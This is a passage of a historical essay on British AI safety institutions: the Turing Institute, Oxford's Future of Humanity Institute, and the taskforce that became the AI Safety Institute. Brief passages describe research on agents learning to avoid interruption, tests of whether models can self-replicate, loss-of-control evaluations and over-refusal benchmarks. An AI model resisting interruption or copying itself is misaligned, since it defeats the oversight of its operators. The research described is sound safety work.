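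An agreed standard lets two auditors test for the same thing and compare their results. But a committee can only standardise a test that already exists, and in 2022 there were few established tests for dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that technical standards for AI were still developing.

Of the Turing's programmes, safe and ethical AI sounds closest to frontier safety. Its head, Adrian Weller, is a machine-learning researcher whose interests include explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and safety (University of Cambridge, *Adrian Weller*). At a Turing event in March 2021, he and Tabitha Goldstaub discussed "safe and ethical priorities for AI", starting from a passage in the AI Council's roadmap that tied public confidence to accountability, ethics and transparency (AIhub, 2021). Robustness and explainability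 are useful for frontier safety too, so Weller's expertise could have been a starting point for a larger effort. However, the £0.6 million that the institute had set aside for safe and ethical AI in March 2025 would have funded only a small part of one.

### Testing language models for lies

The online safety team, led by Bertie Vidgen, came to language models through its work using AI to find hate speech, misinformation, extremism and bullying. A high average score can hide gaps in what such tools detect. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and colleagues, 2022), for example, introduced a set of tests for whether hate-speech detectors could handle abuse that relied on emoji.

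After ChatGPT, some of the same people applied this approach to chatbots. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests. Vidgen had led the Turing's team, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *written evidence (LLM0074)* describes Hannah Rose Kirk as a part-time data scientist at the Turing. Their authorship alone does not make either paper a Turing project.

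*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) was certainly the institute's own work. The researchers took the point of view of someone planning a disinformation campaign, who would need false news articles, fake social media accounts, posts from those accounts and replies to the posts. They wrote 2,200 malicious requests covering these stages, along with 50 harmless ones about elections, and gave them to 13 language models. Some requests were for false local voting information, such as a changed polling date, and others were for invented scandals about members of Parliament.

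Most of the models broadly complied with malicious requests. The few that refused them also refused harmless questions about elections and were more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing perspective, so a developer could not fairly call their refusals a working safeguard.

Williams and colleagues then ran experiments to test whether 2,340 participants could tell the models' writing from a person's. For almost all the models released since 2022, participants failed to recognise the machine's text more than half the time. On average, they judged text from two of the models to be human more often than text that people had written. The models passed as human even in material about specific places in London, which mattered because foreign propagandists have often struggled to sound local.

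This work was much closer to frontier safety than the 2019 guide, because Williams and colleagues asked what a model could do for a malicious user, whatever its developer had intended. They explicitly placed their work within AI safety evaluation and published their tests for others to use. But the study was narrow. Convincing text may not change anyone's vote, and the experiments did not measure whether it would. The researchers also did not test whether an agent could run a campaign on its own.

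### The people who check AI

AI assurance means testing an AI system and documenting whether it meets stated requirements. The government valued Britain's AI assurance industry at £1.01 billion in 2024 and put its workforce at about 12,500, but admitted that the quality of the assurance being sold was unclear. None of the organisations issuing certificates of competence was accredited by the national accreditation service. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools might use measures that could cause harm.

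The Turing worked with the government to research the skills that AI auditors need. According to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025), the research found that auditors had to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. They all needed to know about risks, regulation, ethics and the sector they worked in. Firms were training auditors themselves because practical courses were scarce and expensive, and there was no clear route into the job.

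An auditor with these skills could examine the benefits classifier well. The agent would be harder to audit, partly because auditors often cannot get the information they need from the companies they audit. In the same roadmap, the government announced an £11 million fund for new ways of assuring highly capable AI systems. Officials evidently did not think training more people in existing methods would be enough.

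### Who used the guidance

There is good evidence that officials knew about the Turing's guidance and thought it worth keeping. The National AI Strategy backed Leslie's guide, the NHS lists the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* among its resources, and the government added the same guidance to its own website in January 2025. Innovate UK's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* calls Project ExplAIn "the first and most-cited national guidance on AI explainability in the world", though Innovate UK is part of UKRI and was explaining why the institute deserved more money.

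There is much less evidence that the guidance changed any decisions. Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, reviewed the ICO's work with organisations, but she was an ICO official writing about her employer's guidance. There seems to be no independent study of either document. A useful one would count the projects that departments changed or abandoned after an impact assessment, or test whether claimants who received better explanations were more likely to get mistakes corrected. Without such a study, it is unclear whether many teams followed the process carefully or filled in the forms at the end.

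This body of work was largely irrelevant to anyone who wanted the laboratory that Blair and Hague proposed. By calling it safety, the Turing may even have led ministers to think that someone was dealing with severe dangers from the most capable models. In the Turing's defence, a civil servant in 2019 had far more use for advice on biased data than on superintelligence. Public bodies were using classifiers and scoring systems, which could deprive people of money or liberty, and a public policy programme ought to start with the systems its readers have.

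That reply is convincing for 2019 but much less so for 2024, when officials could open a chatbot in a browser. It is also a better defence of the Public Policy Programme's work than of the gaps in the institute's work as a whole. Leslie could reasonably write for benefits teams, and colleagues elsewhere in the Turing could have studied frontier models. His few lines on reinforcement learning show that people at the institute knew in 2019 that a system could pursue its goal in harmful ways, and the disinformation study shows that its staff could design capability tests.

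### What outlasted the closures

The Turing's project cuts in 2025 did not erase this work, but it is hard to tell from outside how many of the people behind it still had time to continue. The safety workbook was still online in September 2026. The Standards Hub's website still listed Turing staff that August, and Cambridge still described Weller as the institute's head of safe and ethical AI that July. These are weak signs of activity, because web pages often stay online unchanged after the jobs they describe have ended.

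The evidence is firmer where another organisation had a use for the work. The ICO still publishes the ExplAIn guidance, but has put it under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government's new consortium on AI assurance has been developing a skills framework, and techUK's *One year on*, which announces a summit about the roadmap, describes the framework as building on the Turing's research on auditors.

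The institute has also continued to study assurance for defence and security customers. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) examined what was holding back both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them. They worked with Imperial College London and published *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* in January 2026 through the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), its national security policy research centre. They argued that assurance could speed up AI adoption and help the economy grow.

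## How Oxford and Cambridge housed research on AI risk

By 2019, when Leslie's guide included a few lines on systems that learn to pursue a goal in harmful ways, researchers at Oxford had been publishing on that problem for nine years. They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. Cambridge opened the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in 2016. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and researchers at both FHI and CSER thought advanced AI might be one.

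Two of the Turing's founding universities employed people who took the risks of frontier AI seriously years before ChatGPT. But Oxford put its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in the Faculty of Philosophy, and Cambridge put its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in a humanities centre. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024 after a long dispute between FHI and the faculty.

### Who paid and who could hire

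FHI began with a rich man's gift. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, the largest donation in its history at the time. A small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Anders Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first recruits, listed the main later sums in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*:

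| Funder | Period | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift created | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | To 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, an American foundation | 2017 | £1.6 million |
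| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Neither the Turing nor any British research council is on this list, which covers only the main grants and could omit a small fellowship or a joint event. FHI may never have applied to them for funding. Still, Oxford built up its early work on AI risk without major grants from them.

The early funders also affected what FHI studied. Bostrom started with three salaried researchers, who spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was paying for a project on it. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models of catastrophes. AI became a main subject only after 2009, when Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He published it separately in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller and made FHI much easier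 to fund. The 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in FHI's first eleven years, and it let researchers largely choose their own subjects.

They were less free to choose their colleagues. FHI grew to about 40 staff before the pandemic, but it relied on the faculty's administrators to process appointments, and its recruits had to fit Oxford's pay scales. Sandberg recalled that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy. Candidates without a conventional academic career were also hard to appoint. These were serious restrictions for an institute that wanted to work on AI.

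CSER's founders had more standing in their university. They were Huw Price, a Cambridge professor of philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who provided its first funding. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities hosted CSER. Later donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

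Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped set up CSER and became its first executive director. For a while he worked for both. By his own account, he had much less freedom at Cambridge than Bostrom had at Oxford. He was not a professor, and he answered to a board of professors who mostly came from other fields and held different views of what the centre should do. In 2015 he considered resigning.

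CFI began with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. It focused more narrowly on AI than CSER did, but Ó hÉigeartaigh ran only one of its programmes. At Cambridge, people who worried about severe risks from AI therefore had to share control with colleagues who had other interests. This probably diluted their work, but it also gave more senior academics a reason to defend the centres. FHI, by contrast, depended heavily on one man, who by all accounts spent little time on relations with his faculty.

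### From 308 emails to closure

FHI and the faculty were already getting on badly when Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011. His colleagues saw the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the proper process, which it had often ignored. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

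The goodwill did not last. Administrators criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill. FHI's staff had complaints too. One of them had to read and write 308 emails, an amount of work his colleagues named "the Oxford", to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

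Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, the year of the £13.3 million grant. The chair declined to comment. The faculty had too few administrators to hire as fast as the grant allowed, and much of the money remained unspent.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in its closing statement that the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception, but it could no longer reliably replace people who left. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a project forecasting the first wave of COVID-19, wanted to extend the project worldwide. He had an offer of philanthropic money, but the university found it too difficult to accept a grant that would pay outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

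FHI then made matters worse by bypassing the faculty and asking Open Philanthropy to urge the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, which annoyed the university. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom estimated that this set FHI back about a year in its dealings with administrators.

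FHI's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university that year and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg wrote that the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. By June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The university suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues. They wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but the university would discuss that only with Bostrom, the institute's director. In August it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

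FHI's senior staff had meanwhile considered appointing a chief executive to manage the institute, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or moving to the Faculty of Physics. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and the talks with Physics failed. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

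Oxford said very little in public about why it closed FHI. It told the student newspaper Cherwell that the closure had been a "difficult decision" (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied that it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Bostrom said the university had told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him, but neither of its public statements gives a reason for the freeze in 2020, which came before the email became public.

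### Did the faculty object to the subject?

Some of FHI's former staff thought the philosophers looked down on their work. Sandberg remembered "sneers of derision" at topics that later became respectable, though he did not attribute them to the faculty. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have much regard for FHI, and Bostrom complained of "pressure to conform". Staff also suspected the faculty of sabotaging the move to Physics, though nobody has produced evidence of this. If they were right, it would be the best evidence of hostility, because a faculty that merely lacked administrators should have been pleased to hand the institute to someone else.

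The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, is better evidence that the faculty was willing to house similar research. It belonged to the same faculty as FHI and studied how to do the most good, including by protecting the long-term future. Its subjects and some of its philosophical assumptions overlapped with FHI's. Yet GPI was recruiting a senior philosopher, in an advertisement labelled 2021, while FHI was under its freeze. GPI also hired people from another discipline. It advertised a four-year post for a *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* in the Faculty of Philosophy, in partnership with the Department of Economics.

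This comparison is imperfect because nearly all the dated papers on risks from AI in the Global Priorities Institute (GPI)'s online publication list are from 2023 or later. It is therefore better evidence that the faculty tolerated work on the far future than that it tolerated work on AI risk. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason on its website. But the faculty had evidently not decided in 2020 to get rid of everyone who studied human extinction.

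GPI worked differently from FHI. Its researchers wrote papers that philosophers and economists would recognise as work in their own fields, and published many in leading journals. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited articles in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had also become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. A faculty could resent running such an institute even if it was open-minded about AI risk.

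The COVID-19 project is also evidence against the idea that AI was the problem. It had the same difficulty hiring engineers, even though forecasting a pandemic was about as respectable as research could be in 2020.

Almost all the witnesses come from FHI's side, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the magazine that published Ough's article, so their criticisms of FHI are more persuasive than their criticisms of Oxford. Sandberg admitted that the institute had not invested enough in "university politics and sociality" and had made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of the university. In the comments on a forum post by Pablo (2024), also titled *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Carrick Flynn, who had dealt with the 308 emails, wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Ó hÉigeartaigh replied to another reader that Bostrom's incompetence in managing the relationship was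 probably the largest single cause. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left before the freeze, but he had seen a monthly meeting solve problems that his colleagues blamed on the faculty.

The dispute was probably about administration and what a philosophy faculty is for, so it is better evidence that Oxford was indifferent to research on AI risk than that it resisted it. A university that thought the subject urgent would have found a few more administrators, or another department, before letting so much of a £13.3 million grant go unspent.

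### Computer science in a philosophy faculty

FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Many AI practitioners doubted that the subject contained any real science, so FHI's researchers began to publish at AI conferences as well as in philosophy journals.

In 2016, Armstrong co-wrote a conference paper on "safely interruptible" agents. A warehouse robot that learns by trial and error might earn a reward for each box it moves. If its operator often stops it near a doorway, the robot may learn to avoid the doorway, or the operator, because being stopped reduces its reward. Armstrong and his co-author looked for ways to train an agent so that interruptions would not teach it to prevent them. Three years before Leslie recommended built-in overrides, they had explained why a stop button might not be enough for a system that keeps learning.

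Other FHI researchers studied how a person could watch a system during training and block its dangerous actions. Owain Evans and two FHI research scholars helped create a test of whether language models give truthful answers. Ough reported that major developers still use it.

The faculty's hiring rules made it hard to build a large computing group around these people. FHI partly avoided the problem in 2018 by paying for doctoral scholarships, which let students in engineering or computer science work on AI safety without the philosophers having to appoint a computer scientist. This was a sensible way to train researchers, but the students also needed supervisors and eventually jobs, and the hiring freeze made jobs at FHI hard to get.

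Bostrom's employment policy made those jobs less secure. He offered contracts of two or three years, and FHI extended only about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg defended this as a way to take chances on unusual people, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. In a forum comment under Pablo's post, Richard Y. Chappell objected that such contracts deterred mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would not leave a permanent post for a temporary one. His objection is especially strong in machine learning, where a good researcher could also earn far more in industry.

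FHI had more freedom over publication than most academic departments. Bostrom did not require his staff to teach, and as the institute's funding improved, he put less pressure on them to publish in conventional journals. They could spend years on a subject before other academics took it seriously. But a philosophy faculty had little reason to value a conference paper on reinforcement learning, however useful it was to people building AI.

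Several people FHI trained later did influential work elsewhere. Jan Leike, for example, helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to produce answers people prefer. He led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Other former staff joined think tanks and government agencies. When ministers wanted experts on frontier AI in 2023, Oxford had been training them for more than a decade, but many had already left.

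## The 2023 taskforce set up outside the Turing Institute

In early 2023 ministers had almost no frontier AI experts of their own. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, joined DSIT that June to chair a new taskforce. He wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) that the department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate to join two months earlier.

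The Turing, which had about 500 affiliated researchers, publicly welcomed the taskforce in April. It was not among the 11 partner organisations the taskforce had announced by the end of October. By November the taskforce had become AISI, which the Turing also publicly welcomed that month.

### From adoption to testing

The government first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence policy. On 24 April it announced an initial £100 million for what it then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. The purpose was largely economic. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would pay for foundation-model infrastructure and for AI in public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted sovereign capability and wide adoption. They also wanted the models to be safe and reliable, partly so that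 businesses and the public would trust and use them.

This overlapped with the Turing's new strategy, which committed the institute to developing foundation models. The AI Council had also proposed a national foundation-model capability to support open research and responsible adoption as well as national security.

Hogarth's appointment on 18 June, five days after Blair and Hague proposed their own laboratory, came with a different emphasis, on safety. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had decided to hold an international summit on AI safety that autumn, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research before the summit a key focus for the coming months. On 7 September the government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in "evaluating risk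 at the frontier of AI".

Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the government launched it on 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park. AISI kept the safety research and testing. The taskforce's original work on public services and national capability stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work.

### Why the testers sat in a ministry

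The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for AISI, gave three main reasons for creating a public body: companies had no common standard for their own safety tests, outsiders could not verify the results, and the government could not make good rules for a technology it did not understand.

These are good reasons to have a tester that does not belong to an AI company, but they do not rule out a charity. Only the national security argument comes close to doing that. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, made it in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee. She wrote that only governments could run tests on national security matters, because these tests required "very sensitive knowledge" and could have legal consequences for private organisations.

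To find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps are missing from public instructions and what the correct answers are. A list of those answers would be dangerous. The government could still have shared secrets with a team at the Turing, though it would have had less control over them. Donelan did not mention security clearance, and the need for it would not have excluded the Turing, which already worked with GCHQ. The taskforce was itself working with private organisations on biological and cyber risks.

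Access to unreleased models is a stronger reason for setting up the taskforce outside the Turing. In June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the government early or priority access for safety research. A prime minister is well placed to ask for this because the companies know he can propose laws if they refuse, whereas the Turing had no such leverage.

Even so, non-profits could get access. ARC Evals, an American non-profit that became one of the taskforce's first partners, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The British government's access was also voluntary, and at the end of October Hogarth was still working with the companies to secure it. In the founding paper, ministers could say only that they would seek the same access for AISI.

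Pay was an obstacle to recruiting for the taskforce, so it was probably not a reason for putting the taskforce in a ministry. In the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government "the hardest challenge we have faced". He could not match AI companies' salaries, and the taskforce had to follow the same Treasury spending controls as the rest of DSIT. A charity's trustees usually have more freedom over salaries, so the Turing might have been able to offer more with enough funding.

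Hogarth instead offered recruits the chance to join the first team in a G7 government that could test frontier models for danger. AI researchers around San Francisco also helped by urging people they knew to apply. His early recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and specialist safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The Turing's contacts were mostly in British universities, so it would probably have found it harder to reach this group.

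Hogarth measured his progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. This is an odd measure, because fifty people with three years each would score the same as fifteen with ten, but it does show how quickly he was hiring.

The government wanted that speed. It modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and promised Hogarth the same "agility and delegated authority". He reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. His director, Ollie Ilott, had led the prime minister's domestic private office, so he knew how to get decisions from Downing Street. Just under eight months into the effort, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun testing advanced models before their release.

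Hogarth had two bosses, and DSIT's most senior civil servant was accountable for the taskforce's money, but its chain of command was still much shorter than the Turing's.

The Turing would have been an awkward place to build a testing team between that summer and November. Its new chief executive, Jean Innes, still described herself as "incoming" at a parliamentary hearing in September, and EPSRC had not yet renewed the institute's core grant. No minister publicly gave this as a reason for setting up the taskforce elsewhere, so the connection is an inference, but DSIT officials almost certainly knew how much was unsettled.

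### Congratulations and requests

The Turing did not publicly object to any of this. In April its chair, Doug Gurr, congratulated the government on an "exciting investment" and looked forward to helping develop "breakthrough AI applications" safely and ethically. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Innes welcomed AISI and offered it the expertise of the Turing and the universities. She placed AISI in a British tradition of work on "AI safety, ethics and standards", which tactfully implied that the Turing had worked on these subjects first.

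Both statements are weak evidence of what the Turing's leaders thought in private, because they come from government press releases, which seldom include complaints, and the Turing depended on the government for most of its income.

The institute was more specific in its evidence to the Lords inquiry into language models that September. It welcomed the companies' promise of early access and suggested turning it into a regular system for sharing information (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). Companies would tell "a central body in government" how much computing power they had used to train a model, what data they had used and how the model had performed in tests. The Turing's researchers took this idea from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had left FHI two years earlier.

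They also argued that officials should pass the companies' data on to academic researchers, with confidentiality agreements where necessary, because most of the country's public expertise in AI was in universities rather than government. They proposed giving academics early access to frontier models too, because nobody could assess the risks of more capable systems without better tests.

In the same evidence, the institute's researchers warned that criminals and hostile groups might use language models to commit fraud and cybercrime, spread disinformation and get information about building weapons. They admitted that nobody could predict what larger models would be able to do. Their summary of the risks also listed bias, environmental damage and harm to workers, but not loss of control, a risk the taskforce was preparing to demonstrate at the summit.

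Innes and Hogarth appeared together before the inquiry on 12 September, five days after the taskforce changed its name. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Hogarth said that language models were underhyped. He thought the computing used to train them might grow as much as a millionfold within a decade. Innes named disinformation, disruption to jobs and large-scale cyberattacks as the most pressing short-term risks. She also said that Parliament had taken 12 years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation to pass a law on embryology, and that it did not have that long for AI.

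### The Turing at Bletchley Park

Before the summit, the government worked with the Turing, the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution to hear from people who would not attend. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of engagement, officials and their partners held 24 events. Participants broadly shared the government's concern about frontier risks, but they also raised deepfakes, bias and jobs. Some praised the Turing's AI Standards Hub.

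In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of views from a defence think tank, Stephanie Hare criticised the summit's guest list. She argued that official events with the Turing and three other bodies could not replace trade unions, human rights groups and other parts of civil society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees includes the Turing in a long section for academia and civil society, which also includes the Centre for the Governance of AI.

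The taskforce had a more prominent job than the Turing, which had helped to gather opinions beforehand. On the first day, taskforce researchers were to present technical evidence in ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

Ministers kept to much the same division when they planned AISI. They announced that it would "look to work closely" with the Turing as the national institute for AI, but they did not announce a formal partnership. In the founding paper they set out four areas for testing: dangerous capabilities, societal impacts, system security, and loss of control. They named the Turing only under societal impacts, alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Responsible AI UK programme. AISI would build on existing work in that area, on matters such as bias and privacy. Listing the Turing there fairly reflected its strengths,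 given what it had published since 2019. It also meant that the government did not expect the national institute to contribute much to the tests for which it had set up AISI.

### Professors on loan

The universities that owned the Turing were more useful to the taskforce than the Turing was. The taskforce's first research director, Yarin Gal, led a machine-learning group at Oxford and kept his post as associate professor there. His college, Christ Church, announced the appointment in *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, which described him as its tutorial fellow in computer science.

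David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge with a research group on deep learning and AI alignment, helped plan the research programme before the summit. The taskforce announced this as work alongside his university job, not a permanent move. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, later became a research director too. In 2024 AISI listed him with Gal and Geoffrey Irving, and said it had more than 30 technical researchers.

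Others had looser connections with universities. Hogarth was a visiting professor at University College London. Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI in October and became AISI's chief technology officer, had written her Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance. Bristol was to host Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that AISI would have priority access to, and Cambridge had a smaller machine called Dawn.

Gal's arrangement closely resembled that of the Turing's part-time professors, but at the taskforce he worked alongside researchers and engineers whose main job was testing models. The taskforce also did not need the Turing as an intermediary, since it could contact Oxford directly.

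The offer was attractive for an academic because Gal could work on models that no university could afford to train, and he would still have a university post if ministers lost interest. Oxford gave up some of his time but kept him on its staff. He took the job while Oxford's FHI was unable to hire anyone, which is further evidence that the university had no general objection to work on AI risk.

### The same £100 million

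The taskforce and the Turing each received a headline award of £100 million, but the two are hard to compare. The Turing's had to last five years from 2024, an average of £20 million a year, while the taskforce's was an initial sum for which ministers gave no period. Ministers later claimed that the taskforce's money put Britain ahead of every other country in funding AI safety. That was slightly exaggerated, because in April they had intended to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and public services.

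The government promised to fund AISI at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money. Ministers did not state the amount in the founding paper. Reporting by the Associated Press implies a budget of about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million. If that is right, AISI gets about three times the Turing's core grant for 2026–27.

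The difference in total income is much smaller, because the Turing also raises money from other sources and took in £49.0 million in 2024–25. But the Turing has had to split its income among health, defence, the environment and many other subjects, and much of it comes from customers paying for particular projects. AISI can spend nearly all its money on frontier AI. It also has priority on the national AI Research Resource, a network of supercomputers that the government valued at £300 million in 2023. A research group at the Turing would have had to compete for time on those machines.

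### An unfit institute or a job for the state

One explanation for the taskforce is that the government had lost confidence in the Turing and bypassed it. The original plan of April 2023 supports this better than later events do. Ministers wanted to build national capability in foundation models and help schools and hospitals use them. They gave this work to a new unit only weeks after the Turing had claimed some of it in its strategy. They had not yet asked anyone to test companies' unreleased models.

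A less damning explanation for that decision is that the taskforce was also going to buy services for the public sector and help direct spending on supercomputers, which ministers normally want to control themselves. None of the announcements criticised the Turing, and the plan was public before Blair and Hague recommended closing down its AI work.

Others would say that testing companies' models was a job for the state, however good the Turing was. This explains the government's decisions in autumn 2023 much better than those in the spring. The Turing's own researchers accepted part of the argument when they recommended that companies report to a central government body. In September 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, described a similar division of labour in a Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). He said that AISI got early access to models and tested them, and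 that the Turing had begun to study some of the "much broader questions" beyond the government's own work. But he was speaking two years later and did not say why ministers had made the original choice.

A charity could have done some of the testing, as ARC Evals already had. But it would have struggled to combine access to the companies' models with secret knowledge about weapons, and ministers could not have ordered it to change its plans before a summit. The government would probably have wanted its own team even if the Turing had been excellent at this kind of work.

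The taskforce's choice of partners is therefore better evidence of the Turing's standing than the decision to build a team in DSIT. Hogarth was short of skilled people and publicly invited outside organisations to help. By the end of October he had announced partnerships with 11 companies and non-profits, several of them American, but none with the Turing or any university. Turing staff may have helped informally, and the institute later did research with AISI. But if the Turing had already had a team testing models for dangerous capabilities, Hogarth would have had strong reason to make it a partner.

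## British academics and the argument over human extinction

While Ian Hogarth was recruiting for the taskforce in the summer of 2023, British academics were signing rival public statements about whether AI might wipe out humanity. Some thought the danger deserved the same priority as nuclear war, while others thought it was a fantasy that did harm by drawing attention away from people AI was already hurting. They were still arguing in late 2026, by which time the prime minister had taken up the subject too.

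### A sentence and a letter

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The best-known signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

More than a dozen academics at British universities signed too. Oxford's signatories included the engineers Philip Torr and Jakob Foerster, the computer scientists Edith Elkind and Marina Jirotka, the machine-learning professor Maike Osborne and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Another was Eva Vivalt, the director of the Global Priorities Institute, which, like FHI, was part of the philosophy faculty. Cambridge's signatories included Martin Rees, Samuel Albanie and David Krueger. Krueger later helped plan the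 taskforce's research, and Jade Leung, who signed while working at OpenAI, joined the taskforce that October.

Two people at the Turing took opposite sides, though neither was announcing institute policy. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher specialising in AI ethics, signed the statement and listed her affiliations as the University of Edinburgh and the Turing. According to The Herald, Mhairi Aitken, an ethics research fellow at the Turing, told The Times that the story of superintelligent AI was familiar from Hollywood films and compelling, "but it is nonetheless false".

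Two weeks before the statement, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute responded to Hinton's public warnings about language models. They urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had been describing AI's present risks for years, and that these were "real and here now".

The largest British reply came from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, the professional body for computing. On 7 June it began inviting signatures for an open letter to counter "AI doom". BCS wrote that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would do a great deal of good if people made the right choices about how to build and use it. By 14 July, 1,374 people had signed. BCS's *The future of AI* lists, among others, Luciano Floridi of the Oxford Internet Institute and Alan Bundy, professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh.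 It also lists Mariarosaria Taddeo, a faculty fellow at the Turing who also worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Matthew Forshaw of Newcastle University, a Turing fellow who advised the Turing on skills.

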